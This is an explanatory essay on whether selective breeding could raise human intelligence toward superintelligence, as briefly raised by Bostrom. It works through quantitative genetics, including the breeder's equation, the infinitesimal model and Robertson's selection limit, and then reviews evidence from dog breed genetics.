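# Selective breeding of humans for higher intelligence as a route to superintelligence, and the charge that the idea is naive

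## What did Bostrom propose, and what do his critics call naive?

Selective breeding means choosing which individuals become parents so that a trait changes over generations. Farmers have bred crops and livestock this way for thousands of years, and since the nineteenth century various people have suggested doing the same with humans, usually with higher intelligence as one of the main aims. The idea also appears in writing about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The book is mainly about machines, but its second chapter surveys the routes by which such an intellect might arise, including human biology. Bostrom briefly mentions breeding there before turning to the selection of embryos in the laboratory.

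Critics call this naive. They argue that breeders can isolate particular traits, as they did in dogs and tulips, but cannot steadily raise a property as complex as intelligence. Participants in the dispute tend to conflate whether selection can raise intelligence, how far it could do so, and whether the resulting people would be superintelligent. Someone can consistently believe that selection would raise intelligence but not produce superintelligent people, and at least one critic comes close to this view.

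### Terms from testing and genetics

IQ tests are scaled so that the average score is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread in a population, is 15 points. Scores follow a bell curve closely enough that about two people in three score between 85 and 115, about one in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 scores above 145. If a whole population gained one SD, the share scoring above 130 on the old scale would rise from about one in 44 to about one in six.

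Most human DNA is the same in everyone. Where it differs, geneticists call the alternative forms gene variants. Each person inherits one copy of a stretch of DNA from each parent, and so carries zero, one or two copies of any given variant. A few traits, such as Huntington's disease, depend on a single gene. Height and intelligence are polygenic, meaning that many variants influence them, most with tiny effects.

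The simplest model of a polygenic trait is a sum. If *x₁* is the number of copies a person carries of the first variant and *a₁* is the amount that each copy adds, then the genetic part of the trait is

*G* = *a₁x₁* + *a₂x₂* + … + *aₙxₙ*

and so on through some thousands of terms. Geneticists call these additive effects, because each variant adds the same amount whatever the others are. When researchers estimate the *a*'s from a large sample and add them up for one individual, the result is a polygenic score, a prediction of the trait from DNA. Real genes complicate the picture in two ways. Epistasis is interaction, in which the effect of one variant depends on others, so that the sum no longer gives the right answer. Pleiotropy is the influence of one variant on several traits, so that anyone who selects for the first trait moves the others too.

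Heritability is the share of a trait's variation, in one population and one environment, that is associated with genetic variation. Narrow-sense heritability counts only additive genetic effects. IQ has a variance (the square of the SD) of 225, so a narrow-sense heritability of 0.5 would mean that additive effects account for 112.5 of it. A value of 0.5 is realistic, since *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, cites an estimate that common variants explain about half the variation among adults in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

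People often misread heritability, which describes differences between people. A trait can depend wholly on genes and still have a heritability close to zero. Humans have ten fingers because of their genes, but most adults with fewer than ten lost them in accidents, so variation in the number of fingers has little to do with genetic variation.

Heritability within a group also doesn't reveal the cause of a difference between groups. In a standard illustration, a gardener sows half a packet of mixed seed in rich soil and half in poor soil, keeping conditions even within each plot. The differences in height within each plot are almost entirely genetic, but the difference between the plots is entirely due to soil. According to *SRG 4*, IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Over fifty years, that is a gap of 15 points, or a full SD, between people and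 their grandchildren, which arose far too quickly for genetic change to explain it. Yet intelligence was heritable within each of those generations. Likewise, a heritability figure from within one nation or race is no evidence about why two nations or races differ.

Within a single population, heritability matters to a breeder because parents can pass on the genes that raised their scores, but not the effects of good schooling, through their DNA. The change that selection produces in the population's average from one generation to the next is called the response to selection.

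### One paragraph on breeding, several pages on embryos

Bostrom's second chapter has sections on artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain into software), biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. He discusses selective breeding in one paragraph, at the start of the biological section. He writes there that enhancing biological brains is a path to "greater-than-current-human intelligence", and that in principle breeding could achieve it without any technology.

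Bostrom immediately raises objections to the idea himself. A large-scale eugenics programme would confront "major political and moral hurdles", and unless the selection were extremely strong, it would take many generations to produce much. Long before then, biotechnology would offer more direct control over human genetics and make the breeding programme pointless. He later adds that, at twenty or thirty years per generation, even five generations of selection would run well into the twenty-second century.

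Bostrom grants that selective breeding could, in principle, produce intelligence above the current human level, which is far less than superintelligence requires. A population whose average had risen by 20 IQ points would exceed the current level but come nowhere near an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. He later judges that biological enhancement could probably reach at least weak forms of superintelligence, but he bases that judgment on the full development of the genetic technologies he discusses after setting breeding aside.

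Most of those pages concern embryos. In embryo selection, a clinic tests a couple's embryos and implants the one with the preferred score. Clinics already did this in 2014 to avoid single-gene disorders, and Bostrom expected the range of traits on offer to widen as data accumulated. He also describes iterated embryo selection, in which selected embryos supply cells for new eggs and sperm over repeated rounds, so that generations pass without anyone growing up. This would require growing eggs and sperm from stem cells in the laboratory. Like selective breeding, both methods select on inherited differences, but neither requires controlling who marries whom or waiting a century.

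In a passing remark that bears directly on his critics' objections, Bostrom points out that embryo selection requires a great deal of data on which genetic variants go with higher intelligence, but no deep understanding of how genes produce a mind. A traditional breeder needs even less and can start with just a record of how the parents performed.

Bostrom does not recommend any of this. The chapter asks how superintelligence could come about, and he reports the unattractive possibilities in the same level tone as the attractive ones. He suggests, for example, that some countries might encourage genetic selection to breed docility and submissiveness into everyone "outside of the ruling clan", and nobody takes that as advice. He is not neutral about enhancement in general. *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003), an earlier paper of his, is subtitled "A Transhumanist Perspective" and opens with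 an account of transhumanism, a movement interested in using technology to improve the human condition. A reader can fairly suspect some sympathy, but that does not make his paragraph on breeding a plan, especially since he drops the idea three sentences after raising it.

People still tend to exaggerate the passage when they describe it. In one online forum debate, a participant argued that "liberal eugenics" had wide support in certain communities, and said as evidence that *Superintelligence* contained a whole chapter on raising human intelligence by selective breeding. Another participant replied by quoting the single paragraph in full. The first admitted the error and changed "selective breeding" to "genetic selection", but didn't correct "whole chapter". The second then listed the chapter's five sections and pointed out that discussing how something might happen is different from arguing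 that it should. The mistake matters for more than fairness to Bostrom, because an argument that breeding would fail doesn't address most of his discussion unless it also applies to embryo selection.

### The objection, premise by premise

In its compact form the objection runs like this:

1. Selective breeding succeeds by isolating particular traits, as in dogs and tulips.
2. Intelligence is a complex property that rests on very many genes.
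3. So selection cannot raise intelligence linearly.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, that a great many genes influence intelligence. The science writer Carl Zimmer argued in *Dreams of a Eugenicist Planet?* (2003), more than a decade before Bostrom's book, that engineering more intelligence might mean tinkering with thousands of genes. When a reader replied that it would be easier than that, Zimmer allowed that this was a stronger argument than the reader's other one, about engineering a new human species. Enthusiasts accept the same premise. The physicist Stephen Hsu, whose paper *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) is the boldest statement of the optimistic view, holds that variants already present in the world's population could combine to produce a mind far beyond any in history. He reasons that there are thousands of these variants,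 each with a small effect, and that no one has ever carried more than a fraction of the favourable ones.

The same fact therefore supports two opposite conclusions, so it cannot decide between them on its own. The objection also relies on an unstated premise, that selection can act only on traits a breeder can isolate. The dogs and tulips are at most cases where isolation worked, and no number of such cases shows what happens when a breeder selects on a trait with thousands of contributing variants. To support the premise, a critic needs either a reason from genetics why selection should stall on such traits or a record of breeders trying and failing.

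In Mind Matters' *Why Breeding Smarter Humans Won’t Work* (2022), the biochemist Michael Denton argues that choosing particular gene variants to improve intelligence will disturb much else, because almost every gene affects more than one organ or trait, a phenomenon called pleiotropy. He calls this difficulty probably insurmountable. The article includes examples from one of his books. Nearly every coat-colour gene in the house mouse has some effect on body size, and of seventeen eye-colour mutations that X-rays had produced in fruit flies, fourteen also altered the shape of the female sex organs.

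There is good evidence that pleiotropy is common, but much weaker evidence that it blocks selection. The fly mutations had effects large enough to see in the colour of an eye, whereas most variants behind a polygenic trait have effects too small to notice one at a time. The examples also don't measure how much harm would come with a given rise in intelligence. People breed mice for coat colour, which would be impossible if a side effect on body size were enough to defeat selection.

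Denton's argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about dogs and tulips, which depends on breeders being able to isolate other traits but not intelligence. If almost no gene affects only a single trait, then breeders of dogs and tulips never isolated traits in the genetic sense either. They selected for what they wanted and accepted whatever came with it.

Denton also concedes that genetic engineering may be able to raise intelligence slightly. His objection is to how far it could go, and he dismisses the creation of superintelligent people as "pure sci fi". Mind Matters, which published his argument, belongs to a centre that promotes the doctrine of human exceptionalism and so has a stake in the answer. That is a reason to check the argument, but not to discard it.

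He was attacking Hsu. Mind Matters quotes Hsu's estimate that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, and that setting them all to their favourable forms would raise ability to roughly 100 standard deviations above average. The biologist PZ Myers was also answering Hsu when he wrote, in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), that Hsu's case convinces "only the naive", or words very close to that. Hsu's figure is far more extravagant than anything in Bostrom's chapter, and neither man proposes breeding people the way farmers breed livestock. Although the Mind Matters headline is about why breeding smarter humans will fail, the article discusses discarding embryos and editing genes.

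### Two meanings of "linearly"

The word "linearly" in the third line of the objection is ambiguous. It can describe progress over time, meaning that each generation of selection raises the population's average by the same amount. It can also describe how genes combine, meaning that the effects of variants sum, as in the formula for *G* above. A claim that is false in one sense may be true in the other.

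Even if genetic effects are perfectly additive, selection may not keep raising the trait at a constant rate. If a favourable variant makes up a share *p* of all copies in the population, and each copy raises the trait by *a*, then under random mating the variant contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the trait's variance. This contribution is 0.5*a*² when *p* is 0.5, 0.18*a*² when *p* is 0.9, and zero when everybody has two copies. As selection makes favourable variants more common, it eventually uses up the variation it depends on, so without new mutations the gains must shrink to nothing. This takes much longer with thousands of variants than with ten.

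Bostrom agrees with his critics that selection would not keep producing equal gains. His table of the maximum IQ gains from selection shows 4.2 points for picking the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten, 18.8 for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand, so going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. Spreading selection over several generations reduces the problem but does not remove it. For picking one embryo in ten, the table gives "less than 65" points after five generations and "less than 130" after ten. Both figures work out to 13 points a generation, but they are upper limits rather than forecasts, and Bostrom notes that diminishing returns would keep the real gain below them.

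Bostrom openly assumes that genetic effects on intelligence are additive. His table supposes complete information about the common additive variants that underlie the narrow-sense heritability of intelligence, and its single-round figures follow from that model. If heritability is 0.5, additive differences account for 112.5 of the 225 units of variance in IQ. When parents pair at random with respect to the trait, half of the additive variance, 56.25, lies among the offspring of the same couple, so the SD among their embryos is 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, and multiplying 1.54 by 7.5 gives the 11.5 points in the table.

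If the critic's complaint is that the effects of genes do not sum, it challenges a real assumption. But the second premise doesn't support the complaint, because the number of variants doesn't determine how they combine. Even ten thousand variants can add up without interacting. The critic needs evidence of epistasis, or interaction between genes, that would limit selection, since selection can still be effective when genes interact. Suppose a variant adds two points in people who also carry a certain partner variant and nothing in everyone else. If half the population carries the partner, the first variant adds one point on average, and a breeder who picks high scorers will make it more common without knowing that the partner exists. Epistasis does threaten long extrapolation. As selection changes how common the partner is, the first variant's average effect changes too, so a sum estimated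 in today's population becomes a less and less reliable guide to later generations.

Readers of the book were already arguing about this in the comments on *SRG 4*. One complained that biologists were obsessed with lists of genes that each make an independent contribution, even though a variant's effect depends on which others are present. Another replied that additive terms account for most of the heritability, and cited a study of height in which about 9,500 variants accounted for 29 per cent of the variation. The first suspected that anyone who picked the best 9,500 out of several million could do as well by chance. But the same commenter had earlier conceded that evolution has probably favoured genes that work fairly independently of one another. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of variants in every generation, so a variant that helps only in a rare combination seldom gets the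 benefit.

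## How does selection change a trait that depends on thousands of genes?

Breeders still rarely know which genes they are selecting. They measure a trait, choose parents by the measurement and see how the offspring turn out. In *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, the animal geneticist Hill (2010) writes that his field has "unashamedly" treated the genes as a black box. The theory behind this practice therefore bears directly on the claim that selection works only on traits a breeder can isolate.

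### The breeder's equation

The basic formula, which the American animal breeder Jay Lush put into its modern form in 1937, is

*R* = *h*² × *S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the average score of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. The narrow-sense heritability is written *h*². The square is part of the symbol, so a heritability of 0.4 goes into the formula as 0.4. The response to selection, *R*, is the children's average minus the average of their parents' whole generation, if both generations grow up in the same conditions.

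Suppose a population has an average IQ of 100 and only the top 10 per cent, men and women alike, become parents. On a bell curve, the top tenth begins at an IQ of about 119 and averages 1.755 SDs above the mean, so the parents' average advantage, *S*, is 1.755 × 15, or 26.3 points. With a narrow-sense heritability of 0.4, the average rises by 0.4 × 26.3, or about 10.5 points, in one generation. With a heritability of 0.2, it rises by about 5.3 points. Both heritabilities are illustrative, since researchers disagree about the figure and it varies with the population and the environment.

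At the higher heritability, the children average 110.5, compared with their parents' 126.3. *The infinitesimal model* (Barton, Etheridge and Véber, 2017) explains that selection acts on all the variation in a trait, but parents pass on only the additive genetic part. On average, that part accounts for 10.5 points of the parents' 26.3-point lead. The other 15.8 come from everything else, including upbringing, luck on the day of the test and combinations of variants that reproduction breaks up. If the genetic effects are additive and the children pair at random among themselves, there is no further loss, and the grandchildren also average 110.5.

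A breeder can increase the response by choosing fewer parents, but with diminishing returns. The top 1 per cent of a bell curve averages 2.67 SDs above the mean, so selecting the top 1 per cent instead of the top 10 per cent raises the response by only about half. Selecting in only one sex halves the response. If every woman became a mother and only the top tenth of men became fathers, *S* would be the average of 26.3 and zero, and a heritability of 0.4 would yield about 5.3 points.

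The equation does not include the number of genes. A trait that depends on ten thousand variants will respond as much in the first generation as one that depends on ten, if their heritabilities and selection differentials are equal. The number of genes matters in later generations because selection changes how common each variant is, and with it the genetic variance. Hill points out that an exact prediction for those generations would therefore require the effect and frequency of every variant. Breeders have never had that information, so they use an approximation.

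### The infinitesimal model

The approximation goes back to a 1918 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Biologists had been arguing since 1900 over whether Mendel's discrete genes could account for traits such as height, which vary continuously. Fisher showed that they could if many genes each contributed a little. The infinitesimal model extends this idea by treating a trait as the sum of infinitely many genes, each with an infinitely small effect. Hill calls the model practical but biologically unrealistic.

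As Barton and colleagues define the model, the genetic values of a couple's children follow a bell curve centred on the average of the parents' genetic values, and its spread is the same whether the parents are high or low. If *V₀* is the genetic variance within a family and *V* is that of the whole population, the averages of randomly formed couples have a variance of *V*/2, and their children add *V₀* to it. The population settles where *V* = *V*/2 + *V₀*, so *V* = 2*V₀* and half of the genetic variance lies within families, as in the calculation behind Bostrom's table. With a heritability of 0.4, the genetic values of full siblings have an SD of 6.7 IQ points. Because this spread doesn't depend on the parents' scores, a breeder can still select among the children of high-scoring parents.

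Francis Galton saw this pattern in sweet peas forty years before Fisher's paper. Seeds from plants grown from small seeds varied in weight as much as seeds from plants grown from large ones, and Galton wrote that he was "certainly astonished" to find this.

Barton and colleagues explain the pattern with a counting argument. In a simplified version, everyone has one copy of each DNA site that affects the trait, and each site is equally likely to hold a favourable or an unfavourable variant. The table shows how many favourable variants a person carries if their genetic value is two SDs above average, for three different numbers of sites, along with two further consequences of the same assumptions.

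| Number of sites | Favourable variants carried at 2 SDs above average | Genetic variance left if the whole population averaged that level | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 (100%) | none | 2 SDs above average |
| 100 | 60 (60%) | 96% | 10 SDs above average |
| 10,000 | 5,100 (51%) | 99.96% | 100 SDs above average |

With four sites, an individual at two SDs has every favourable variant and selection has nowhere left to go. With ten thousand, the same individual has 51 per cent of them, against 50 per cent for the average person. A breeder could move the whole population up by two SDs and leave the frequency of each variant almost where it was. (Hsu's figure of 100 SDs for 10,000 variants matches the bottom row, and it depends on effects continuing to add far outside the range in which anyone has measured them.)

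This is why many small effects give a longer response than a few large ones. Alan Robertson stated in *A theory of limits in artificial selection* (1960) that, of two traits with the same additive variance, the one with fewer genes has the lower limit and reaches it sooner. The response is also smoother with many genes. If three genes account for most of a trait, progress is uneven as each one spreads, and losing one by chance is a serious setback. Losing one of ten thousand variants would make no noticeable difference. According to Barton (2022), specialists have long understood that the variation behind adaptation is spread over very many genes, and that selection could not work efficiently otherwise.

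No real trait has infinitely many genes, so the model is only an approximation. Barton and colleagues prove that its error grows over time, at most in proportion to the number of generations divided by the square root of the number of sites. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (2022) covers traits in which the effects of a gene's two copies do not simply add, and finds that the model stays accurate for a number of generations around the square root of the number of sites, or about a hundred generations for ten thousand sites. In both results, the approximation fails if the population becomes too inbred or individuals become too extreme, which matters for superintelligence. Near the highest value the variants can produce, few combinations give the same value, and the spread within families collapses. The model still holds when genes interact, according to Barton's *How does epistasis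 influence the response to selection?*, if there are enough genes that selection on each is weak.

### How offspring exceed every ancestor

Choosing which existing individuals breed can produce one better than any that has existed, because offspring can combine favorable variants from both parents. Suppose that a trait depends on four sites, each with a plus or a minus, and that an organism scores one point for each plus. One parent is + + − − and the other is − − + +, so both score 2. Each offspring inherits each site at random from one parent or the other, so there are sixteen equally likely combinations. One of the sixteen scores 4, four score 3, six score 2, four score 1 and one scores 0. The average is still 2, but five of the sixteen score higher than both parents.

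The breeder now picks two of the offspring that scored 3, say + + + − and + + − +, and mates them. All of their offspring have a plus at the first two sites. A quarter score 4, half score 3 and a quarter score 2, so the average has risen to 3, and the best score higher than any of their ancestors. This required no mutation, because the favourable variants were there from the start, in different individuals. If the breeder then mates two 4s, all their descendants score 4 and the score stops rising.

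With more sites the effect is much larger. If half the population has the plus at each of 100 sites, the average individual carries 50 pluses, with an SD of 5. If selection raises the frequency of every plus to 90 per cent, the average rises to 90. An individual in the original population had a chance below one in ten million billion of carrying 90 or more, so the average individual after selection would almost certainly have more pluses than anyone in an original population of eight billion.

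### Why the gains shrink

Selected parents resemble one another more than randomly chosen people do, so their offspring vary less. Geneticists call this the Bulmer effect, after Michael Bulmer. It arises because a selected parent who lacks one favourable variant usually carries others that compensate.

*Emerging issues in genomic selection* includes a demonstration with two sites, whose favourable variants are A and B. At first, a quarter of the population has neither variant, a quarter has only A, a quarter has only B and a quarter has both. Selection then makes the group with both 50 per cent larger and the group with neither 50 per cent smaller. Before selection, 50 per cent of those with A also had B, as did 50 per cent of those without A. Afterwards the figures are 60 per cent and 67 per cent. Both variants have become more common, but carriers of one are now less likely than non-carriers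 to have the other. The variants therefore partly offset each other, which reduces the variance of their combined effect.

Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, calculated how large this effect is in livestock. When breeders select the top 5 per cent on the animals' own records, the response per generation settles 7 per cent below its initial level if the heritability is 0.10, 14 per cent below if it is 0.25 and 21 per cent below if it is 0.50. When they select on predictions from DNA instead, the response falls by 27 per cent, whatever the heritability. Applying the same method to the earlier example, with the top tenth as parents and a heritability of 0.4, gives gains of 10.5 IQ points in the first generation, 9.1 in the second, 8.7 in the third and about 8.6 in each generation after that.

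The loss of variance levels off because the variance within families survives. Bulmer (1974), in *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability*, showed that the lost variance returns quickly once selection stops, as reproduction shuffles the variants back into random combinations. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome shuffle more slowly, which makes the loss greater. In the livestock populations simulated in *Effect of manipulating recombination rates on response to selection*, the genetic variance after 72 generations was only 31 per cent of what it would have been had the variants been independent. In the infinitesimal model without linkage, the floor is 50 per cent.

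In real herds the loss can be modest. Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020), in *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, estimated that a French breed of dairy sheep had lost about 13 per cent of its genetic variance among females, 10 per cent through the Bulmer effect and 3 per cent through chance.

The permanent losses of variance come from changes in how common the variants are, since a favourable variant adds nothing to the variance once it has spread to everyone (become "fixed"). Rare favourable variants delay the decline because they add more variance as they spread. By the earlier formula, 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*², a common variant's contribution falls from 0.42*a*² to 0.18*a*² as selection takes it from 70 to 90 per cent, but a rare one's rises from 0.18*a*² to 0.42*a*² as selection takes it from 10 to 30 per cent. Hill gives this as one reason variance declines so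 slowly in practice.

### Population size and Robertson's limit

Favourable variants can also be lost by chance. Each child receives one of a parent's two copies of each gene at random, so a variant that few parents carry may not reach the next generation, however useful it is. This happens more often when there are fewer parents. Geneticists measure the risk by the effective population size, *N*, which is the number of parents in an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate as the real one.

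To work out how selection and chance combine in a breeding programme, Robertson extended results that the geneticist Motoo Kimura had published in 1957. Consider a variant that adds 0.15 IQ points per copy, in a population where the top tenth become parents. (About 8,000 such variants, all at a frequency of 50 per cent, would together produce a heritability of 0.4.) Kimura's formula, with Robertson's measure of how strongly a breeder's choices favour each variant, gives these chances that the variant eventually spreads to everyone:

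| Effective population size | Variant begins at 50% | Variant begins at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 7% |
| 50 | 85% | 17% |
| 500 | over 99% | 83% |

Without selection the chances would be 50 per cent and 5 per cent, so in a population of ten, selection on this variant does little better than luck. Luck also does lasting damage when the founding group is small. If a single couple founds the line, a variant that makes up 5 per cent of copies in the wider population has an 81 per cent chance of being absent from the start, and later selection cannot bring it back.

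From this Robertson derived a limit on the total response. In a population of effective size *N*, chance removes a fraction 1/(2*N*) of the genetic variance in each generation. If the gains shrink in step, they run *R*, *R*(1 − 1/2*N*), *R*(1 − 1/2*N*)² and so on, and this series adds up to

total response = 2*N* × *R*

where *R* is the gain in the first generation. With an effective size of 50, the population loses 1 per cent of its variance per generation and ends up 100 times as far from its starting point as the first generation took it. It covers half of that distance in about 1.4*N* generations, here 70.

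Robertson assumed that the effects of genes are additive and that selection on each gene is weak compared with chance. He also assumed two variants per site, no linkage between sites, no opposing natural selection and no new mutations. He listed several of these assumptions as defects and thought the theory was probably more useful for designing and interpreting experiments than for exact prediction. Barton and colleagues cite a survey of selection experiments in which the response after fifty generations, relative to the response in the first generation, was somewhat smaller than the infinitesimal model predicts.

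Taken literally, the formula predicts an IQ gain of 1,050 points (100 times 10.5), more than any test could measure. Progress would stop long before that, perhaps because of harmful side effects or because the genes' effects stopped adding up. The time needed to reach half the limit is more informative. It is seventy generations, or 1,750 years at 25 years per generation, so on Robertson's assumptions even a breeding population of fifty would keep most of its useful variation for longer than any plausible programme would last. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* applies the same reasoning to mice bred for longer legs. Their effective population size was 46, so their limit should lie about 90 generations away.

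Selecting for the fastest immediate gain also lowers the final limit. Suppose a breeder can measure 1,000 animals per generation. Keeping the best 100 yields more than twice the immediate gain of keeping the best 500, but Robertson showed that the final limit depends on the number of parents multiplied by the intensity of selection, and that product is greatest when the breeder keeps half. Keeping fewer loses variation that could have produced later gains.

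Small populations also bring inbreeding. Related parents share more ancestral DNA, and a child who inherits the same stretch from both has no variation there to reshuffle, which reduces the variance within later families. Inbreeding also exposes harmful variants that need two copies to act, often lowering fertility and survival. Selection speeds up inbreeding because the highest scorers tend to come from the same few families, making the effective population smaller than the number of parents. According to *Impact of selection on effective population size* (2007), some animal breeders responded by limiting how many offspring they took from their most extreme animals.

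Mutation adds genetic variation. Hill puts the amount at about 0.1 per cent of heritability per generation across many traits and species. This is negligible over five human generations, but over hundreds it can sustain a response to selection by itself, and *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that even genetically uniform populations respond to selection after a delay. But many mutations are harmful, so a breeder who relies on new mutations for occasional gains also has to weed out the harmful ones.

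### What the theory leaves of the objection

According to this theory, selection works the same way whether a trait depends on one gene or thousands. A breeder selecting for a coat colour that depends on one variant gets the whole response within a few generations, after which there is no variation left to select. Selection on thousands of variants changes the frequency of each only slightly, so it can continue for far longer. More genes therefore prolong the response to selection, contrary to the premise that breeding only isolates traits. Selection on a score requires additive variance in that score and enough parents to preserve it. Breeding for IQ would fail without additive variance, but so would breeding for a single-gene trait that didn't vary.

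Selection changes whatever the breeder measures. Selecting on IQ would favour every additive genetic variant that raises test scores, and some of those variants might increase patience with tests more than the ability to reason.

The critics' point about "linearly" is stronger, if they mean equal gains in every generation. In the worked example, repeating the first generation's gain would add 53 points after five generations, but the Bulmer effect reduces the total to about 46. That shortfall of about a seventh is too small to show that selection cannot raise intelligence. Fixation, chance losses and inbreeding would reduce the gains further over many more generations. A population averaging 46 points above today's would also be so far outside existing data that the equation's assumptions, especially additivity, would need separate evidence.

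## What do dog breeding and tulip breeding show?

The theory of selection gives no reason to expect breeding to stall on a trait influenced by thousands of genetic variants, so the objection depends heavily on its historical examples. Critics cite dogs and tulips as proof that breeding works by isolating particular traits. They are largely right about the appearance of dogs.

### Size, legs and coat

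A Great Dane weighs roughly thirty times as much as a Chihuahua, according to *You talkin’ to me?* (2024). A few genes account for much of that range. In *Highly heritable and functionally relevant breed differences in dog behaviour*, MacLean, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues (2019) found that variants in the region around one growth gene, IGF1, accounted for about half of the variation in body mass across breeds. In the study of human height mentioned earlier, about 9,500 variants accounted for 29 per cent of the variation.

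The genetics of leg length are even simpler. Dachshunds and corgis have short legs largely because a copying error inserted an extra copy of another growth gene, FGF4, in the wrong part of the genome. *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022) compared 55 tiny dogs with 1,841 dogs of average size and found by far the strongest association in the genome at one such insertion. The study also confirmed earlier findings that link particular genes to white spotting, brindle patterns, and the length and texture of fur.

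MacLean and colleagues attribute this simple pattern to dogs' history of small founding populations followed by strong selection in different directions. A mutation that drastically shortened the legs would soon disappear among wolves, but a breeder who likes the look can mate carriers with one another until the whole line has it.

So the critics' first premise fairly describes much of what breeders did to the appearance of dogs, though it is less accurate for size than for coats. Morrill and colleagues linked a dozen regions of the genome to height, and the model that predicted height best used 2,733 variants. Its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the measured heights of 310 dogs. Breeders changed size through a few variants with large effects and many with small effects, without knowing about any of them.

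### How much breeds differ in behaviour

Behaviour is closer to intelligence than fur is, and its genetics look quite different. Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, about half of them purebred, about behaviours such as howling, retrieving and coming when called, and collected DNA from 2,155 of the dogs. Genetic differences accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in answers to 38 of the 83 questions about behaviour, and for about half of the variation in retrieving. But in purebred dogs from 78 breeds, breed accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour on average. Its effect on the physical traits that define breeds was about five times as large.

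If breed accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in a trait, it is a poor guide to an individual dog, but breeds can still have different averages. The SD of the breed averages is 0.3 times the SD among all dogs (the square root of 0.09), or 4.5 points on a scale like that of IQ. A breed two of these SDs above the typical breed would average 109, and more than a quarter of its dogs would still score below 100. The survey results look much like this. About 40 per cent of golden retrievers were in the top quarter for friendliness towards people, compared with 22 per cent of mixed-breed dogs. Labradors howl less than any other breed, but 8 per cent of their owners said their dog howled at least sometimes.

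Owners may describe the dog they expected to get. To reduce this problem, Morrill and colleagues studied 1,002 mixed-breed dogs with less than 45 per cent of their ancestry from any one breed. More than 26,000 volunteers tried to guess the ancestry of such dogs from photographs and short videos, and on average they identified only about a fifth of it. Among the mixed-breed dogs, those with more border collie ancestry were still more responsive to commands, so the breed's reputation for responsiveness has some genetic basis. Labrador ancestry had no significant effect on friendliness, although owners of purebred Labradors rate them as unusually friendly.

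MacLean and colleagues combined questionnaires about some 14,000 dogs from 101 breeds with DNA from other dogs of the same breeds, and arrived at much higher figures. They estimated that genetic similarity among breeds accounted for an average of 51 per cent of the variation across breeds in fourteen behavioural traits, with the highest figures for trainability (73 per cent) and aggression towards strangers (68 per cent). These figures are compatible with the 9 per cent because MacLean's model treats all members of a breed as equally related and measures how far genetically similar breeds behave alike. Such breeds can behave alike on average even if individual dogs within each breed vary widely.

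Whole breeds are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. In Morrill and colleagues' data, for example, a genetic variant seemed to affect how well a dog could concentrate among distractions. The variant lay next to FGF5, the gene for long fur, and the association disappeared once they allowed for coat length. The variant probably had nothing to do with concentration, and long-haired dogs just happened to score differently from short-haired ones.

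Despite these differences, both teams concluded that many genes influence dog behaviour. In MacLean's data, the strongest variant for each trait accounted for 15 per cent of the variation on average, though his team warns that such figures tend to be inflated. The regions Morrill's team identified accounted for 53 per cent of the heritability of physical traits but only 21 per cent for the main dimensions of behaviour. The rest presumably comes from variants whose effects are too weak to detect in a sample of that size.

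The teams disagree about whether breeders selected for behaviour. MacLean and colleagues found that breeds differed in all fourteen traits more than chance would produce. Morrill and colleagues looked for stretches of DNA that differ unusually strongly between breeds, and found them in 39 per cent of the regions linked to physical traits but 7 per cent of those linked to behaviour. They concluded that the typical behaviours of breeds come mostly from thousands of years of earlier selection, and that the breeders of the past 160 years concentrated on looks.

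They may be right about the timing, but the missing signal is weak evidence. As the infinitesimal model predicts, selection on a highly polygenic trait hardly changes the frequency of any single variant, so a test that looks for large changes at particular places in the genome would miss it. Morrill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that detecting subtle recent selection would take hundreds of thousands of samples.

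A team led by Emily Dutrow at NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, grouped dogs by older lineages instead of modern breeds. According to Scientific American's *Deep Dive Ties Together Dog Genetics, Brain Physiology and Behavior*, the method came from cell biology, where researchers use it to work out how cell types are related. The team's paper, *Domestic dog lineages reveal genetic drivers of behavioral diversification* (2022), used DNA from over 4,000 dogs and wild relatives and behavioural surveys of more than 46,000 dogs. It describes ten lineages, each with its own behavioural tendencies. In sheepdogs, the distinctive genetic variants clustered around genes that guide growing nerve fibres to their targets. Most of the differences between lineages were in DNA that regulates genes rather than DNA that codes for proteins.

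Herding in dogs is evidence against the claim that breeders can only isolate simple traits. It is a complicated behaviour involving many genes, and people seem to have changed it by keeping the dogs that herded well, without isolating anything. But nobody ran the process as an experiment, so there is no record of how strongly they selected or how fast the dogs responded.

Morrill and colleagues found that breed had a small average effect on behaviours that are themselves heritable, in pet dogs from breeds defined mainly by their looks. Their 9 per cent figure doesn't prove that breeding can't change behaviour. Many readers took the paper to mean that breeds have almost no inherited behaviour of their own, according to *Natural Born Detourers*, a 2025 study of learning in working breeds.

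### Breeds on problem-solving tests

*Breed differences in dog cognition associated with brain expressed genes* (2020) reports that researchers still knew much less about the genetics of dogs' thinking than about the genetics of their shape, diseases or athletic ability. The larger studies since then have found some differences between breeds, mostly small and mostly in how the dogs interact with people.

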